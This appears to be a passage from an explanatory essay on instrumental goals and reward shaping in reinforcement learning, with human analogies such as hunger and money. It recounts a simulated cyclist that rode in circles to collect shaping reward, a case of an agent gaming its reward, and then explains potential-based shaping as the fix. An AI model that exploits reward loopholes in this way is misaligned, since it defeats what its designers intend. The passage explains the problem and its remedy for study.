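Wanting useful things for their own sake can also save a lot of thought. A traveller who simply likes having a charged phone doesn't have to work out every evening whether she will need it tomorrow. Evolutionary biologists explain hunger and the desire to play in a similar way. Both help animals survive and reproduce, but an animal doesn't have to know that to eat or play. In computer simulations of evolving reward functions, the rewards that evolve often include subgoals, which speed up learning because an agent rewarded only at the end may take a long time to find out what leads there.

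An agent rewarded for useful steps may not do the task as a person would, depending on how it gets the reward. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for moving closer to its destination, and it learned to ride in circles because it gained reward on the way in and lost none on the way out. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a remedy in 1999. Designers give each state a score and reward the agent for the *change* in score, so it loses on the way out whatever it gained on the way in.

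In the three-state example, designers could use the values in the table as scores. Reaching the instrumental goal brings a bonus of 97.1, reaching the terminal goal adds about 1.9 more, and returning to the common state subtracts 99.0. The bonuses cancel over a full round, and staying at the instrumental goal brings no bonus. Always moving on is still the best policy, and the agent is rewarded much earlier.

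Another method scores actions instead of states. The agent gets 0 for the best available action and a penalty for any other, based on how much worse it is. As Marklund and colleagues note, the best policy stays the same if these penalties are exact, but agents did poorly in experiments where the penalties were only approximate.

People rarely calculate such bonuses, but some of their desires work in a similar way. Hunger fades after a meal, so people leave the table. If the agent in the three-state example got its mistaken reward only on arriving at the instrumental goal, and −1 for each further step there, it would move on. The desire for money has no such natural limit. Someone who likes money for its own sake may do very well while poor, because almost anything they want requires more of it, but may then keep saving long after they have enough.

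Wanting a means for its own sake is fairly safe when the desire fades once satisfied, when having the means soon leads to the end anyway, or when the agent will notice that the means has stopped helping. It is riskier when the agent could keep collecting the means indefinitely but would lose the supply by reaching the end. A traveller who enjoys coach rides will probably still get off at the right town because the coach stops there and her client is waiting, but she might stay on if she had a season ticket and nobody expected her.
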